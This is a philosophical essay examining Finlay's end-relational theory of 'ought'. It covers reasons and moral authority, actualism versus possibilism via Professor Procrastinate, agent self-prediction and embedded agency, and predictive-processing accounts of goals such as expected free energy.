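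*Why 'Ought' Detaches* argues that the standard linguistic theory of words like "ought" also suggests a solution to the detaching problem, so the problem alone doesn't favour Finlay. In that theory, which comes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, the circumstances determine which possible worlds are relevant, and a set of goals, laws or ideals ranks them. Roughly, "must *p*" means that *p* is true in all the highest-ranked worlds. To explain "ought" this way, one has to say what the ranking is, whereas Finlay needs no ranking because he adds the end to the circumstances.

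Finlay argues that his definition also gives better results in some cases. Suppose you want to go to Harlem, and you also want to kiss the footballer Ruud van Nistelrooy, who will be on the A train. If the ranking of worlds includes both goals, you kiss him in all the best worlds. Some versions of the standard theory therefore imply that you have to kiss him to go to Harlem. On Finlay's definition this is false, because in some worlds you reach Harlem without kissing him.

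Impossible ends cause trouble for both theories. If you are locked in jail, there are no worlds in which the circumstances hold and you reach Harlem. Any claim about what you must do to get there is then true on Finlay's definition, because there are no exceptions to it. The usual formula for conditional probability also fails, since it requires dividing by zero. Finlay would rather reject the formula than deny that we can talk sensibly about what is probable in impossible circumstances.

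### The weight of reasons

"Max ought to surrender" seems to imply "Max has more reason to surrender than to do anything else," and vice versa. Daan Evers argues that Finlay can't explain this connection as a matter of logic.

Finlay also explains reasons in terms of probability. A fact is a reason for an act, relative to an end, if it helps explain why the act makes the end more likely. In Evers's example, you want to pocket a ball at pool. The fact that chalk stops the cue from slipping is a reason to chalk it, because it explains why chalking the cue makes you more likely to pocket the ball. When there is only one end, you have most reason to do the act that makes it most likely, which is also what Finlay thinks you ought to do.

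This account runs into difficulty when there are two ends. Suppose the police are holding an innocent man for Max's crime and will release him only if they arrest Max. If Max mingles, he has a 60% chance of escaping. If he surrenders, the man has a 50% chance of going free. The first probability is higher, but Max may still have more reason to surrender, since the man's freedom may be more important than Max's. We can't solve this by combining the two ends into one, because nothing Max does can achieve both. Some further end might let us compare them, but Evers sees no guarantee that one always exists, or that it would give each reason the right weight.

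This account leaves out the importance of an end. Finlay suggested to Evers that expected utility could supply it, and *Weight for Stephen Finlay* (Evers 2011) develops the suggestion. The weight of a reason then depends on the probability of success and the importance of the end, which in turn depends on how much a person cares about it. But the logical connection now fails, because mingling can be the best way to escape without having the highest expected utility, if the speaker cares more about the innocent man.

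Finlay could restore the connection by saying that "ought" is always relative to the end of maximising expected utility. Evers thinks Finlay has good reasons not to. In the example of the bag, only the back door maximises expected utility, so Max takes the back door in every world where he achieves that end. This would mean that he must take it, and "ought" would no longer differ from "must" in such cases. Every "ought" would also become a claim about what somebody prefers, which Finlay wants to avoid, especially in moral cases.

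Evers concludes that the connection between "ought" and the balance of reasons is conversational rather than logical. People usually say that someone ought to do something only if they care more about that act than about the alternatives, so we can infer how they weigh the reasons. Evers adds that "the balance of reasons" is hardly an everyday phrase, so ordinary speech gives little evidence of a logical connection.

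This is a reasonable defence of Finlay's account of "ought". But it limits how much of normativity probabilities can ground, because the weight of reasons also depends on how much people care about different ends. The account remains naturalistic, since caring is a psychological state, but caring isn't a prediction.

### Is the question still open?

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that nobody could define "good" in terms that aren't normative. Whatever natural property someone proposes, such as being pleasant, a competent speaker can agree that a thing has it and still wonder whether the thing is good. If the two expressions meant the same thing, the question would make no sense. The argument seems to work equally well against definitions of "ought".

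Finlay asks us to test the end-relational definition by supposing we know that an act is more likely than any alternative to bring about a certain end. Is it what one ought to do to bring about that end? Finlay can't conceive of the answer being "no", except because of some other end. The instrumental "ought" doesn't express approval, though critics may feel that a definition without approval leaves something out. For example, a detective can judge that one ought to use poison to commit murder undetected, without approving of the murder.

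Finlay seems right about the question with the end included, but whether Max ought to mingle, with no end mentioned, remains an open question. A defender of the theory can say this is because knowing that mingling is the best way to escape doesn't answer the question until we know which end it is about. This explanation works only if every "ought" has an end, which Moore's followers would deny.

In *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), Finlay extended the project to "good" and "reason". Janice Dowell and Alex Worsnip doubted that the book had succeeded in reducing normative language by analysing its meaning, and Dowell recommended a different method. Finlay answers them in *Reply to Worsnip, Dowell, and Koehn* (2020). The alternative to analysing meaning is to look for a reduction that, like the reduction of water to H₂O, doesn't follow from the meanings of words. Either kind would do for grounding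 normativity, but much of the evidence for Finlay's theory comes from how people use "ought", so the second kind would need further support.

### Moral "oughts" and their authority

We don't usually mention an end when we make a moral claim, and we don't withdraw the claim when we learn that someone doesn't share our ends. If Max turns out to have no interest in escaping, an adviser will probably stop telling him he ought to mingle. But someone who thinks that citizens ought not to condone torture by their government will say so even to citizens who don't care about the victims. Philosophers call such uses of "ought" categorical.

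Finlay thinks that even these have an unstated end, such as that nobody inflicts suffering on innocent people. He explains how they work using Paul Grice's theory of conversation, on which listeners work out what speakers mean by assuming that they are trying to be understood. A listener who hears an "ought" without an end looks for one in the context. The end may have already come up in the conversation, or it may be one of the listener's own goals. If the "ought" is about a thing with an obvious function, the end is that function, so we can say that a thermostat should switch the heater on, even if it doesn't. If none of these is available, the speaker must be assuming an end that everyone present urgently cares about.

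In a moral dispute, the speaker sometimes talks as if the listener cares about the end, even when the listener obviously doesn't, as a way of demanding that they care. Finlay compares this to a parent who says "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" just after a child has belched. The parent knows that the child belched and says this to demand better manners. Similarly, someone who condemns torture states a fact about what would prevent suffering and demands that others care about preventing it.

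The theory has more difficulty with claims about ultimate ends. With its end supplied, "Suffering ought not to be inflicted on innocent people" becomes the trivial truth that, in order that nobody inflicts suffering on innocent people, nobody ought to inflict it. Finlay replies that people use trivial truths for serious purposes, as when they say "A fact is a fact", and that the speaker's demand is what matters here. Finlay admits that this interpretation is speculative. A related worry is that people who make moral claims don't think they are talking about probabilities and ends. Finlay answers that people can use a word competently without being able to explain what they mean by it.

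Many critics object that moral claims lose their authority on this account. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Authoritative Normativity*, illustrate what authority might be with the example of Lyra, a seven-year-old whose rule is that everyone in her treehouse must wear a hat. A hatless adult who puts their head in to announce dinner breaks the rule, whether or not they care about it. So a rule can apply to people regardless of what they want and still have no real authority over them. Most people think that the prohibition on torture does have real authority.

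Finlay can say that we care far more about suffering than about hats, which explains why we take rules about suffering more seriously than rules about hats. But our concern doesn't give someone who is indifferent to both any more reason to obey the rules about suffering, and such a person needn't be wrong about any fact. Finlay accepts that there is no "ought" that is independent of all ends. For a critic who believes that the torturer is making a mistake, whatever the torturer cares about, this is the main problem with the theory. The account of moral demands doesn't lessen the problem, because it explains why moral claims sound authoritative without showing that they are.

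Richard Joyce makes a similar complaint about theories that treat moral claims as relative to standards. Joyce says people would have been outraged if a judge at Nuremberg had kept adding "by our moral standards" to the condemnation of war criminals. Finlay replies that the judge's claim would be about human wellbeing and how the Nazis had damaged it, and wouldn't mention anyone's attitudes. This is a good answer to the charge that moral claims are really about ourselves. But it doesn't explain why the defendants should have cared about human wellbeing, which is what the critics want to know.

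The demand for authority is strongest when ends conflict. McPherson and Plunkett describe someone who believes morality requires staying to help and prudence recommends taking the money and running, and who then asks what they ought to do, given all this. Finlay thinks people usually settle such questions by a further end, such as minimizing regret. In Greek myth, King Cepheus had to choose between saving his kingdom and saving his daughter Andromeda. Finlay would say that if those had been his only two ends, there would have been no fact about which he ought to choose. Cepheus could still have deliberated about what to do, but not about what he ought to do.

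Howard and Laskowski (2023), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, argue that such questions have an answer that doesn't require a special, authoritative kind of normativity. They think that what you ought to do depends on the balance of all your reasons, and that moral reasons differ from reasons of etiquette only in weight, much as dollars differ from cents. Finlay can't simply adopt this view, because it assumes that all reasons can be weighed on a single scale. On Evers's version of the end-relational theory, the weights come from how much a particular person cares about each end, so two people who agree about every probability can still disagree about whether Cepheus should save his daughter.

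In *Beyond Normativity*, Finlay (2023) considers the whole debate futile. Philosophers have had the same argument about "ought", "value", "reasons" and "authority" in turn, and Finlay blames a systematic ambiguity in all these words. If that is right, defining a new authoritative "ought" won't settle the dispute, because the new term will be ambiguous in the same way.

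## What an agent must predict about itself

On the end-relational theory, what Max ought to do depends on how likely each escape route is to work. That depends partly on the building and the police, and partly on Max, who may be too broad for the back window or prone to panic in a crowd. An agent's model of itself, or self-model, can cover at least four things.

| What the model covers | A question Max might ask | When a task calls for it |
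|---|---|---|
| Body | Will I fit through the window? | The body's shape affects the result, and is unknown or can change |
| Abilities | Would I reach the roof if I tried? | Some options are harder to carry out than others |
| Dispositions | Do I panic in crowds? | The agent may react in ways it can't control at the time |
| Future choices | Will I stay in hiding tomorrow, or go home? | The value of acting now depends on what the agent does later |

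Many systems succeed without predicting anything about themselves. An on/off thermostat keeps a room within bounds without any information about its own parts, and a look-up table can guide a robot through a long series of repairs. The model that Richens and colleagues recover from a general agent includes some of the agent's abilities, such as how often a robot lights a boiler when it presses the ignition. But it doesn't include how likely the robot is to press the ignition, so their theorem doesn't show that general agents must predict their own choices.

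### A robot that modelled its own body

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University reported on a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its body. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor on each joint and two tilt sensors, but no information about how its parts fitted together. It made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then generated 15 candidate models of the body to explain the data, and looked for the movement on which their predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the program used the result to improve the models. After 16 such cycles, the program used the best model to work out how to walk.

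The robot found the right arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 trials with this method, compared with 7 and 8 of 30 with two alternatives that used random movements. The engineers then shortened one leg to 9.7 cm. The robot's estimate of the new length was wrong by an average of 2.2 cm with this method, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm with the alternatives. With a revised model, the robot found a different gait and kept moving forward.

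The method still got the arrangement wrong in more than half of the trials, and the engineers used the most successful one for the walking tests. Other robots could already recover from damage without a self-model, but they needed hundreds or thousands of physical tests. So a robot can use a model of its body to avoid lengthy trial and error, but it can succeed without one. The goal of moving forward came from the engineers, not from the self-model.

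More recent experiments test whether AI systems can predict their own dispositions. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews conflicting results. One team found that a language model predicted its own behaviour in new cases better than a second model that had learned to predict the first. Another team studied 21 models and found no sign of such privileged access to their own dispositions. This dispute may not matter much for achieving goals, since Max can notice that he keeps panicking in crowds, just as his friends can.

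### Agents inside their environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which turns button presses into pictures on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his mind and work out which presses give the best result without thinking about himself. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change.

Alexei's problem has the form

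argmax over a of f(a)

where f(a) is the value of the result of action *a*. To use this formula, an agent has to be able to consider any action as an input. For Emmy this is harder, because her action is just another fact about the environment, and she may already know what it will be. Suppose she can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10, the probability that she takes the $5 is zero. The usual formula for the expected value of taking the $5 then requires dividing zero by zero.

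Agents that reason by proof face a stranger problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let P be the sentence "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." If the program could prove P, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true.

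So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove this about itself. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. With enough time, the program therefore proves P and takes the $5. More computation doesn't correct the mistake, and the program never takes the $10, so it never observes what would have happened.

Finlay's definition suggests how an adviser could avoid both problems. The adviser leaves Emmy's inclinations out of the circumstances and treats the two bills as equally likely choices. Given that she ends up with $10, she certainly took the $10 bill, so that is what she ought to do. But this requires separating what Emmy will do from what would happen if she did something else. This is easy for an outsider, but Demski and Garrabrant regard it as an open problem for an agent reasoning about itself.

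Emmy is also smaller than her environment, so she can't store a detailed model of all of it. She can't store an exact copy of herself as one of her parts either, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. A compact description of herself may still fit. For example, a program can print its own code by storing a template and inserting the template into itself.

Zhang and colleagues prove that some programs must contain such a description. Their theorem is about programs that can write anything they like in any part of their own code, leave the rest unchanged, and still have this ability afterwards. It has two hypotheses:

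- **Self-containment:** nothing outside the program supplies any of its code.
- **Directedness:** the program computes each change itself, from its current code and any inputs it receives.

Under these hypotheses, the program must contain a description of its whole working part and an interpreter that expands the description. The proof uses the case where the change alters nothing. To produce the "new" version, the program must still write out all of its code. A finite text can't contain an exact copy of itself as a smaller part, so the program must generate its code from a description.

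The proof assumes that every change involves writing out a complete program. A program that could overwrite one line in place wouldn't have to reproduce the others. Zhang and colleagues also count any built-in instruction that gives a program its own code as outside help, so a program that uses one isn't self-contained.

Ordinary goal pursuit hardly ever meets these conditions. A thermostat doesn't modify itself. The Cornell robot revised its self-model and its gait, but not the program that made those revisions. People can give up smoking without a description of their brains. Evolution has changed organisms, but mutations occur regardless of whether they help the organism, so evolution doesn't satisfy directedness.

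A program with a complete description of itself still couldn't predict everything about its own performance. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible new version of a program, whether that version meets a given standard.

### Professor Procrastinate

Most agents never rewrite their own code, but many have to account for what they will choose later. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's influential 1986 paper discusses the standard example, which comes from the philosopher Holly Smith. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give the student mediocre comments, and the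 student will get a second-rate offer. If she accepts but never writes the review, the student will get no offer.

Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 4 and 0. The professor is able to write the review, but she knows that if she accepts, there is only a 0.2 chance that she will. Accepting is therefore worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

which is less than the 4 she can secure by declining. Actualists hold that what she ought to do depends on what she would do later, so she ought to decline. Possibilists hold that it depends on what she could do. Since accepting is part of the best course open to her, she ought to accept. The same choice arises in planning. A planner that assumes the best action at every later step values accepting at 10, and one that predicts the professor's actual behaviour values it at 2.

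Actualists object that following the possibilists' advice can lead to disaster. *Probabilism* (2023) gives the example of a doctor, Stella, who can cure Bob with two injections. The first alone would kill him, and Stella would not go on to give the second. It is hard to believe that she ought to give the first. Actualists also point out that a friend who knew the professor well would tell her to decline.

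Possibilists can reply that the best advice isn't always true. Fred Feldman imagines that hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, but the child always does the opposite of what we tell him. We should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. Possibilists can also accept the conditional claim that the professor ought to decline, given that she won't write the review. They deny only that her unwillingness cancels her obligation to accept and write it.

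Their main objection to actualism is that it lets people off too easily. The professor would escape an obligation to help the student just because she is unreliable. A more extreme example is a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, although he could kill nobody. But possibilism has a similar problem, because it allows people to neglect their faults. Suppose Andy could spend the evening playing video games and then give money to charity tomorrow, but in fact he will give only if he spends the evening reading about poverty. Possibilism permits him to play the games, because playing tonight and giving tomorrow is one of the best courses open to him.

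Possibilists also argue that, by a simple principle of logic, if the professor ought to accept and write the review, then she ought to accept. Jackson and Pargetter reject this inference. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their distinction between evaluating options and selecting which options to compare. If the question is whether to accept or decline, the professor ought to decline, because declining is worth 4 and accepting is worth 2. But if we compare whole courses of action, she ought to accept and write the review, which is worth 10.

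She can't do both, but Jackson and Pargetter argue, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that she can still do everything she ought to do. If she accepted and wrote the review, she would have no obligation to decline, because that obligation depends on her not writing it if she accepts. This removes the contradiction, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, critics can object that it doesn't settle which obligation should guide her.

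*Probabilism* argues that actualism and possibilism each give the right answer in only some cases. If Bob will die tomorrow without treatment, there is little to lose by giving the first injection, and Stella should probably try. Likewise, if declining were worth only 1, the professor should accept, even with a 0.2 chance of writing the review. If declining is worth 4, she should accept only if that chance is above 0.4. *Probabilism* bases this approach on the claim that free actions have only a probability until someone performs them. We can use the probabilities without accepting this view of freedom, since the professor doesn't know what she will do either way.

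The probability of a lapse may also depend on what the agent is inclined to do now. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a procrastinator who has to make a phone call but would rather play a computer game. If he is inclined to call now, he can expect that he would also call later, so he might as well play first. But if he is inclined to play now, he has no reason to think he will call later, so he had better call now.

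According to Schwarz, this can happen only in causal decision theory, which leaves out what an act indicates about things it doesn't cause. Evidential decision theory avoids the problem because it uses the probability that he will call later given that he plays now.

### When self-prediction becomes an excuse

In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines a friend who comes into some money and says, "I'm probably going to take it to the track and gamble it away." The prediction may be accurate, but the friend seems to be treating a decision as something to speculate about. The philosopher Berislav Marušić thinks this is always a mistake when the action is up to us, because we evade responsibility for the action if we use evidence to predict it instead of deciding what to do.

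White accepts this only for the choice someone is making now. If you are wondering whether to get out of bed, the prediction that you will stay there is no reason to stay or to get up, because you can make it false by getting up. But predictions about later choices can be relevant. Suppose you would like to phone your mother on Mother's Day, but you usually end up saying something cruel. You could reasonably send an email instead, because a resolution made now probably won't last. You can do so while accepting that you would be responsible for what you said on the phone.

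In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) goes further and argues that we can be certain what we will decide and still have to decide it. You use evidence to work out whether you will do something, but you decide whether to do it by considering reasons for acting. Suppose you pay neuroscientists to implant a chip that will make you decide to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning, you give up on the walk and stay on the couch, still confident that the chip will change your mind. At 7:30 you think, "eh, fine," and decide to go. Hieronymi sees no need to suppose that you lost your confidence before deciding.

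According to Hieronymi, a decision is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on it. If you have a 30% chance of developing a disease and can do nothing to change that, you have nothing to decide, even though the outcome is uncertain. By contrast, you may be certain that you will marry your partner, but whether you do still depends on your decision. The professor's 80% chance of not writing the review differs from the chance of the disease because she can still decide to write the review after accepting.

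White also thinks there are limits on how we may use predictions about our later choices. Pierre's friend has told him a secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, when it will impress a popular crowd. If he would betray his friend anyway, revealing it now may have a higher expected value than waiting. White still considers this reasoning an attempt to excuse a betrayal.

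Pierre and someone who sends the email differ in their reasons. The person sending the email wants to spare their mother's feelings, which is also a reason for the best course, a kind phone call. Pierre reveals the secret to become popular, which is a reason against the best course, keeping the secret, and his duty to his friend outweighs it. White proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint" for cases where we settle for a second-best course because we expect to fail at the best one. In these cases, we may not count any reason for preferring the second-best course to the best one in favour of the second-best course.

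The constraint can change what the professor is permitted to do. Suppose 1 of the 4 points for declining comes from the student's second-rate offer, and the other 3 come from a weekend trip that the professor can take only if she declines. The trip is a reason to decline rather than accept and write the review, so the constraint excludes it. Declining then has 1 point and accepting has 2, so she is not permitted to decline. She would be permitted to decline if all 4 points came from the student's offer.

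The constraint seems right about Pierre, but it doesn't cover every case. It allows the murderer to cite the ten lives he would save, because concern for those lives is no reason to prefer killing one person to killing nobody. It also doesn't apply to Patty, who is trying to give up smoking but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes to save $10 in case she starts again. Saving money is compatible with giving up for good, but having cigarettes in the house makes a relapse more likely. White is unsure whether we need a further constraint for such cases or whether the higher risk is enough to explain what is wrong with keeping the pack.

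If White is right, what the professor ought to do depends on more than the probabilities and total value of each outcome, which are the same whether or not 3 of the points come from the trip. It also depends on which reasons would be outweighed if she could rely on herself, and a prediction of her behaviour doesn't include that information.

### Which choices should "ought" leave open?

Finlay leaves Max's inclinations out of the circumstances in a case that involves only one choice. The professor has two choices to make and is likely to lapse in the second. The result can reverse depending on whether the professor's inclinations about that second choice are also left out.

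Suppose the end is that the student gets a job, and the values 10, 4 and 0 reflect the student's chances: 100% if the professor accepts and writes the review, 40% if she declines, and 0% if she accepts and doesn't write it. The table shows three ways to apply Finlay's definition.

| What counts as equally likely | Chance that she accepts and the student gets a job | Chance that she declines and the student gets a job | Probability that she accepted, given a job | She ought to |
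|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting and declining, with a 0.2 chance of writing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | Decline |
| Accepting and declining, and then writing and not writing | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.56 | Accept |
| Accepting and writing, and declining | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 | Accept |

The first method gives the actualist's answer, and White's argument about present and later choices supports it. The professor can choose now whether to accept, and so can overturn any prediction about that choice, but she can't settle now whether she will write the review. The third method gives the possibilist's answer and corresponds to Finlay's reply to Evers's rooftop example. Evers's alternative, keeping the real odds, corresponds to the first method.

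Whether the professor ought to accept also depends on the end. If the end is for the student to get a job with the help of the professor's own review, all three methods imply that the professor ought to accept, however unlikely she is to write the review, because that end can't come about any other way.

Finlay could accept both answers, as Jackson and Pargetter do, because they answer different questions. The first question compares accepting with declining, and the second compares whole courses of action. The first seems more useful for a professor who has to reply to the student today, since deciding to accept won't ensure that she writes the review. But if she declines, she does what she ought by that standard, even though she could have done much more for the student. Her unreliability counts as a failure only if we also compare whole courses of action, since she could have accepted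 and written the review but didn't.

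## Goals stored as predictions

Some neuroscientists and philosophers propose that a goal is a kind of prediction, one that a system makes true by acting. They think the difference between goals and predictions is smaller than it seems in cases like Professor Procrastinate's. She wants the student to get a job, and she predicts that she probably won't write the review. Evidence about her habits should change the prediction, but it gives her no reason to stop wanting the student to succeed. The proposal matters for grounding because, on Finlay's theory, predictions determine what ought to happen only relative to an end. If ends are predictions too, an account of norms may need only predictions.

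### Two ways to remove an error

The proposal comes from predictive processing, a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals from the senses, compares its predictions with the actual signals, and works to reduce the difference, called prediction error.

A system can reduce a prediction error by revising the prediction or by changing the world. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds but whose hand is empty. They can drop the expectation or pick up the cup. Kulveit thinks neuroscientists largely accept that the brain predicts its sensory input. Active inference, the further claim that the same machinery guides action, is more controversial.

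Which way a system goes depends on how much weight, or precision, it gives to the expectation and to the evidence. Suppose a system expects a room to be at 20 °C and its thermometer reads 14 °C. If it gives them equal precision, Bayes' rule (with the usual bell-shaped uncertainties) puts the new estimate halfway between them, at 17 °C. If the expectation has 99 times the precision of the reading, the new estimate is

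(99 × 20 + 1 × 14) / 100 = 19.94 °C

The expectation works as a goal because it hardly changes, so almost all of the error remains until a heater warms the room.

### The dark room

A person who sits in a dark, silent room and predicts darkness and silence will hardly ever be wrong. If the brain's only aim is to reduce prediction error, it's unclear why people don't all look for such a room and stay there.

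The standard reply is that people have optimistic priors, firm expectations that things will go well for them. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum) gives the examples of a full stomach and a body temperature of around 37 °C. As the person in the dark room gets hungry, the expectation of a full stomach produces larger and larger errors, which the person can reduce only by leaving the room to eat.

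This explains why people leave the room, but the explanation depends entirely on what they expect. A system that firmly expected darkness and an empty stomach would stay until it starved, with no error to correct. So reducing error doesn't determine what counts as success. Kulveit guesses that evolution fixed a few expectations about the body by connecting the brain to older chemical control systems. If so, the standard for success comes from the history of the organism's ancestors, as it does on the selected-effect theory of functions.

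Optimistic priors must also persist despite much contrary evidence. An animal in a cold place without food must keep expecting warmth and food, or it will stop looking for them. Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who calls such expectations "systematic misrepresentations of the environment".

Junker and colleagues also discuss a dilemma from the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose someone's motive for drinking is the firm prediction "When I am thirsty, I drink water." This prediction must resist evidence, because if a long thirst could weaken it, they might get used to being thirsty instead of searching for water. But it must also change at once if they learn that the water is contaminated. They could add "unless the water is contaminated", but they would need a similar exception for every other reason not to drink. Someone with separate beliefs and desires can adapt more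 easily, because they can stop wanting tap water and start wanting bottled drinks without changing the rest of their beliefs.

If the professor's aim of writing the review is a firm prediction that she will write it, it contradicts her estimate that the chance is only 0.2. The philosopher Andy Clark avoids this contradiction by treating desires as predictions of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way. But the professor can make such predictions about both writing and declining, so Clark has to explain why one of them moves her to act. He appeals to the precision of the predictions, but as Junker and colleagues point out, a defender then has to explain what sets the precision without appealing to what she wants.

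### Scoring policies by expected free energy

Junker and colleagues argue that predictive processing now comes in two versions, and that people often confuse them. Optimistic priors belong to the older one. The newer one goes back to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, and in it a system gives each available policy a score:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

The lower the score, the more likely the system is to follow the policy. Risk measures how far the observations that the system predicts under the policy differ from the ones it prefers. Ambiguity measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. The usual formula for risk is a divergence between two probability distributions,

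risk = Σ q(o) ln( q(o) / p(o) )

where *q*(*o*) is the predicted probability of the observation *o* under the policy and *p*(*o*) is its preferred probability.

Suppose a system prefers its thermometer to read "warm" with probability 0.9 and "cold" with probability 0.1. Under policy A, lighting the stove, it predicts a warm reading with probability 0.8. Under policy B, closing the shutters, it predicts one with probability 0.3. The risks are

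A: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04

B: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03

If the thermometer is reliable, neither policy has any ambiguity, so the system chooses A.

| Policy | Predicted chance of a warm reading | Risk | Ambiguity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: light the stove | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| B: close the shutters | 0.3 | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| C: move to a room with a broken thermometer that reads "warm" 80% of the time at any temperature | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
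| D: switch on an electric heater that always works | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Policy C does worse than A because its readings carry no information about the room. Policy D, the electric heater, is certain to produce a warm reading, but it scores worse than the stove, which fails a fifth of the time. This is because the system treats the preferred probability of a warm reading, 0.9, as a target to match, and 0.8 is closer to it than 1 is. Decision theory would rank D first if warmth had any value and the policies cost the same. Raising the preferred probability to 0.999 also puts D first, so a designer can avoid the problem, but only by choosing the number to produce the desired behaviour.

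The score also explains why a system would leave a dark room even if it had no bodily needs. Suppose its preferred probabilities for light and darkness are both 0.5, which in this formula is a preference for variety rather than indifference. If it stays, it will certainly see darkness, and the risk is ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69. If it explores a house in which half the rooms are lit, the risk is zero. Neither policy has any ambiguity, because the system can always tell whether a room is lit, so it explores because that has the lower risk.

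The preferred outcomes in this example are thermometer readings, so the score doesn't distinguish between a warm reading produced by the electric heater and one produced by a candle under the thermometer. Filan raises a similar worry about the cup of tea, since someone who expects to see a cup shouldn't be able to satisfy that expectation by looking at a picture of one. Friston and colleagues have since proposed preferences about the hidden states that cause observations, which would let a system prefer a warm room rather than just a warm reading.

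### Are preferred outcomes still predictions?

Programs that use expected free energy usually store the system's beliefs about its surroundings in two tables. One lists what the system will probably observe in each state, and the other lists how states change under each policy. A third table contains the preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but only ever encounters blue. The agent learns to expect blue, but the third table stays the same, so it still prefers red. Professor Procrastinate could likewise prefer to write the review while assigning a probability of only 0.2 to writing it.

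Friston and colleagues still define preferred outcomes as outcomes that the agent expects, before it has any evidence, to bring about. Junker and colleagues reply that a "belief" in this literature is just a probability distribution, which needn't be a belief in the ordinary sense. The agent uses the preferred outcomes as the benchmark for choosing policies, and learning about the environment doesn't change them, so they are desires even if they are called beliefs. Junker and colleagues therefore call the newer version Humean, after Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

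This seems right, and it makes the newer version less useful for grounding norms. The preferred probabilities are an input to the score, just as the value of each outcome is an input to expected value and the good set is an input to Virgo and colleagues' theorem. Reducing practical norms to norms on belief would require goals to be beliefs in the ordinary sense.

A system could instead learn its preferences the same way it learns its beliefs. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Noor Sajid and colleagues in which agents come to prefer whatever they observe most often. When the agents encountered obstacles more often than the goal, they learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a diner who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up happily eating it every night for life. A thermostat that learned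 this way in an unheated house would come to prefer the cold, so its failure to heat the house would count as a success.

### Goal-models

Predictive processing has also inspired less formal proposals. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) suggests thinking of a goal as a model of how an agent wants the world to be, which is the same type of thing as its model of how the world is. We can then talk about the distance between the two and about moving towards a goal. Ngo contrasts goal-models with utility functions, which assign a number to every possible state of the world.

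Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". An economist's utility function can rank any two baskets of goods, but only by a few simple features. An architect's idea of a great cathedral includes how every part fits with the others, but it may not rank two flawed cathedrals or determine whether a larger chance of one is better than a smaller chance of the other. Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions to ask about an architect who refuses to compromise.

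Max can't avoid the question, because he has to choose between a safer escape without his money and a riskier one with it. He can't tell which to prefer from a model of the perfect escape. Ngo partly accepts this. A rocket already locked on to a target only needs to correct its course, but a school student who wants to run a large company first has to compare plans by their chances of success. Ngo suggests that people make such choices to fit their conceptions of themselves, such as "I'm a good person", and that they protect these conceptions partly by looking away from evidence against them. In that case, the conceptions have the same weakness as the thermometer with the candle under it.

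A commenter on *On Goal-Models* describes AI programs that get their actions from a predictive model and a goal. A decision transformer, for example, learns to predict recorded behaviour, such as past Atari games. To make it play, someone specifies that the player eventually wins, and the program generates the actions it would predict in that case. It plays decently without a utility function, but it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win.

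Max's hatred of crowds caused this same problem for Finlay's definition, and Finlay solved it by treating Max's options as equally likely. A decision transformer would need a similar correction, such as dividing the probability of each action given a win by the action's overall probability. Kulveit describes action in active inference similarly, as finding the most likely position of my muscles given that I will be holding the cup. Without some such correction, the system will tend to repeat its habits.

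### Continuing a record of right conduct

A series of posts on Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), a model of intelligence, ties goals to predictions more directly. *A Brief Introduction to Algorithmic Common Intelligence, ACI . 1* borrows the word "precedent" from common law for past events and behaviour in which an agent did the right thing. Under ACI, an agent should keep behaving the same way.

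*ACI 3 The Origin of Goals and Utility* makes this more precise. A judgement function assigns 1 to histories in which the agent does the right thing and 0 to the others. The utility of a possible future is the probability that it is right, and the agent's goal is the future with the highest utility. According to the post's main theorem, this goal is also the most probable continuation of the precedent, so setting a goal is the same task as predicting how a sequence continues.

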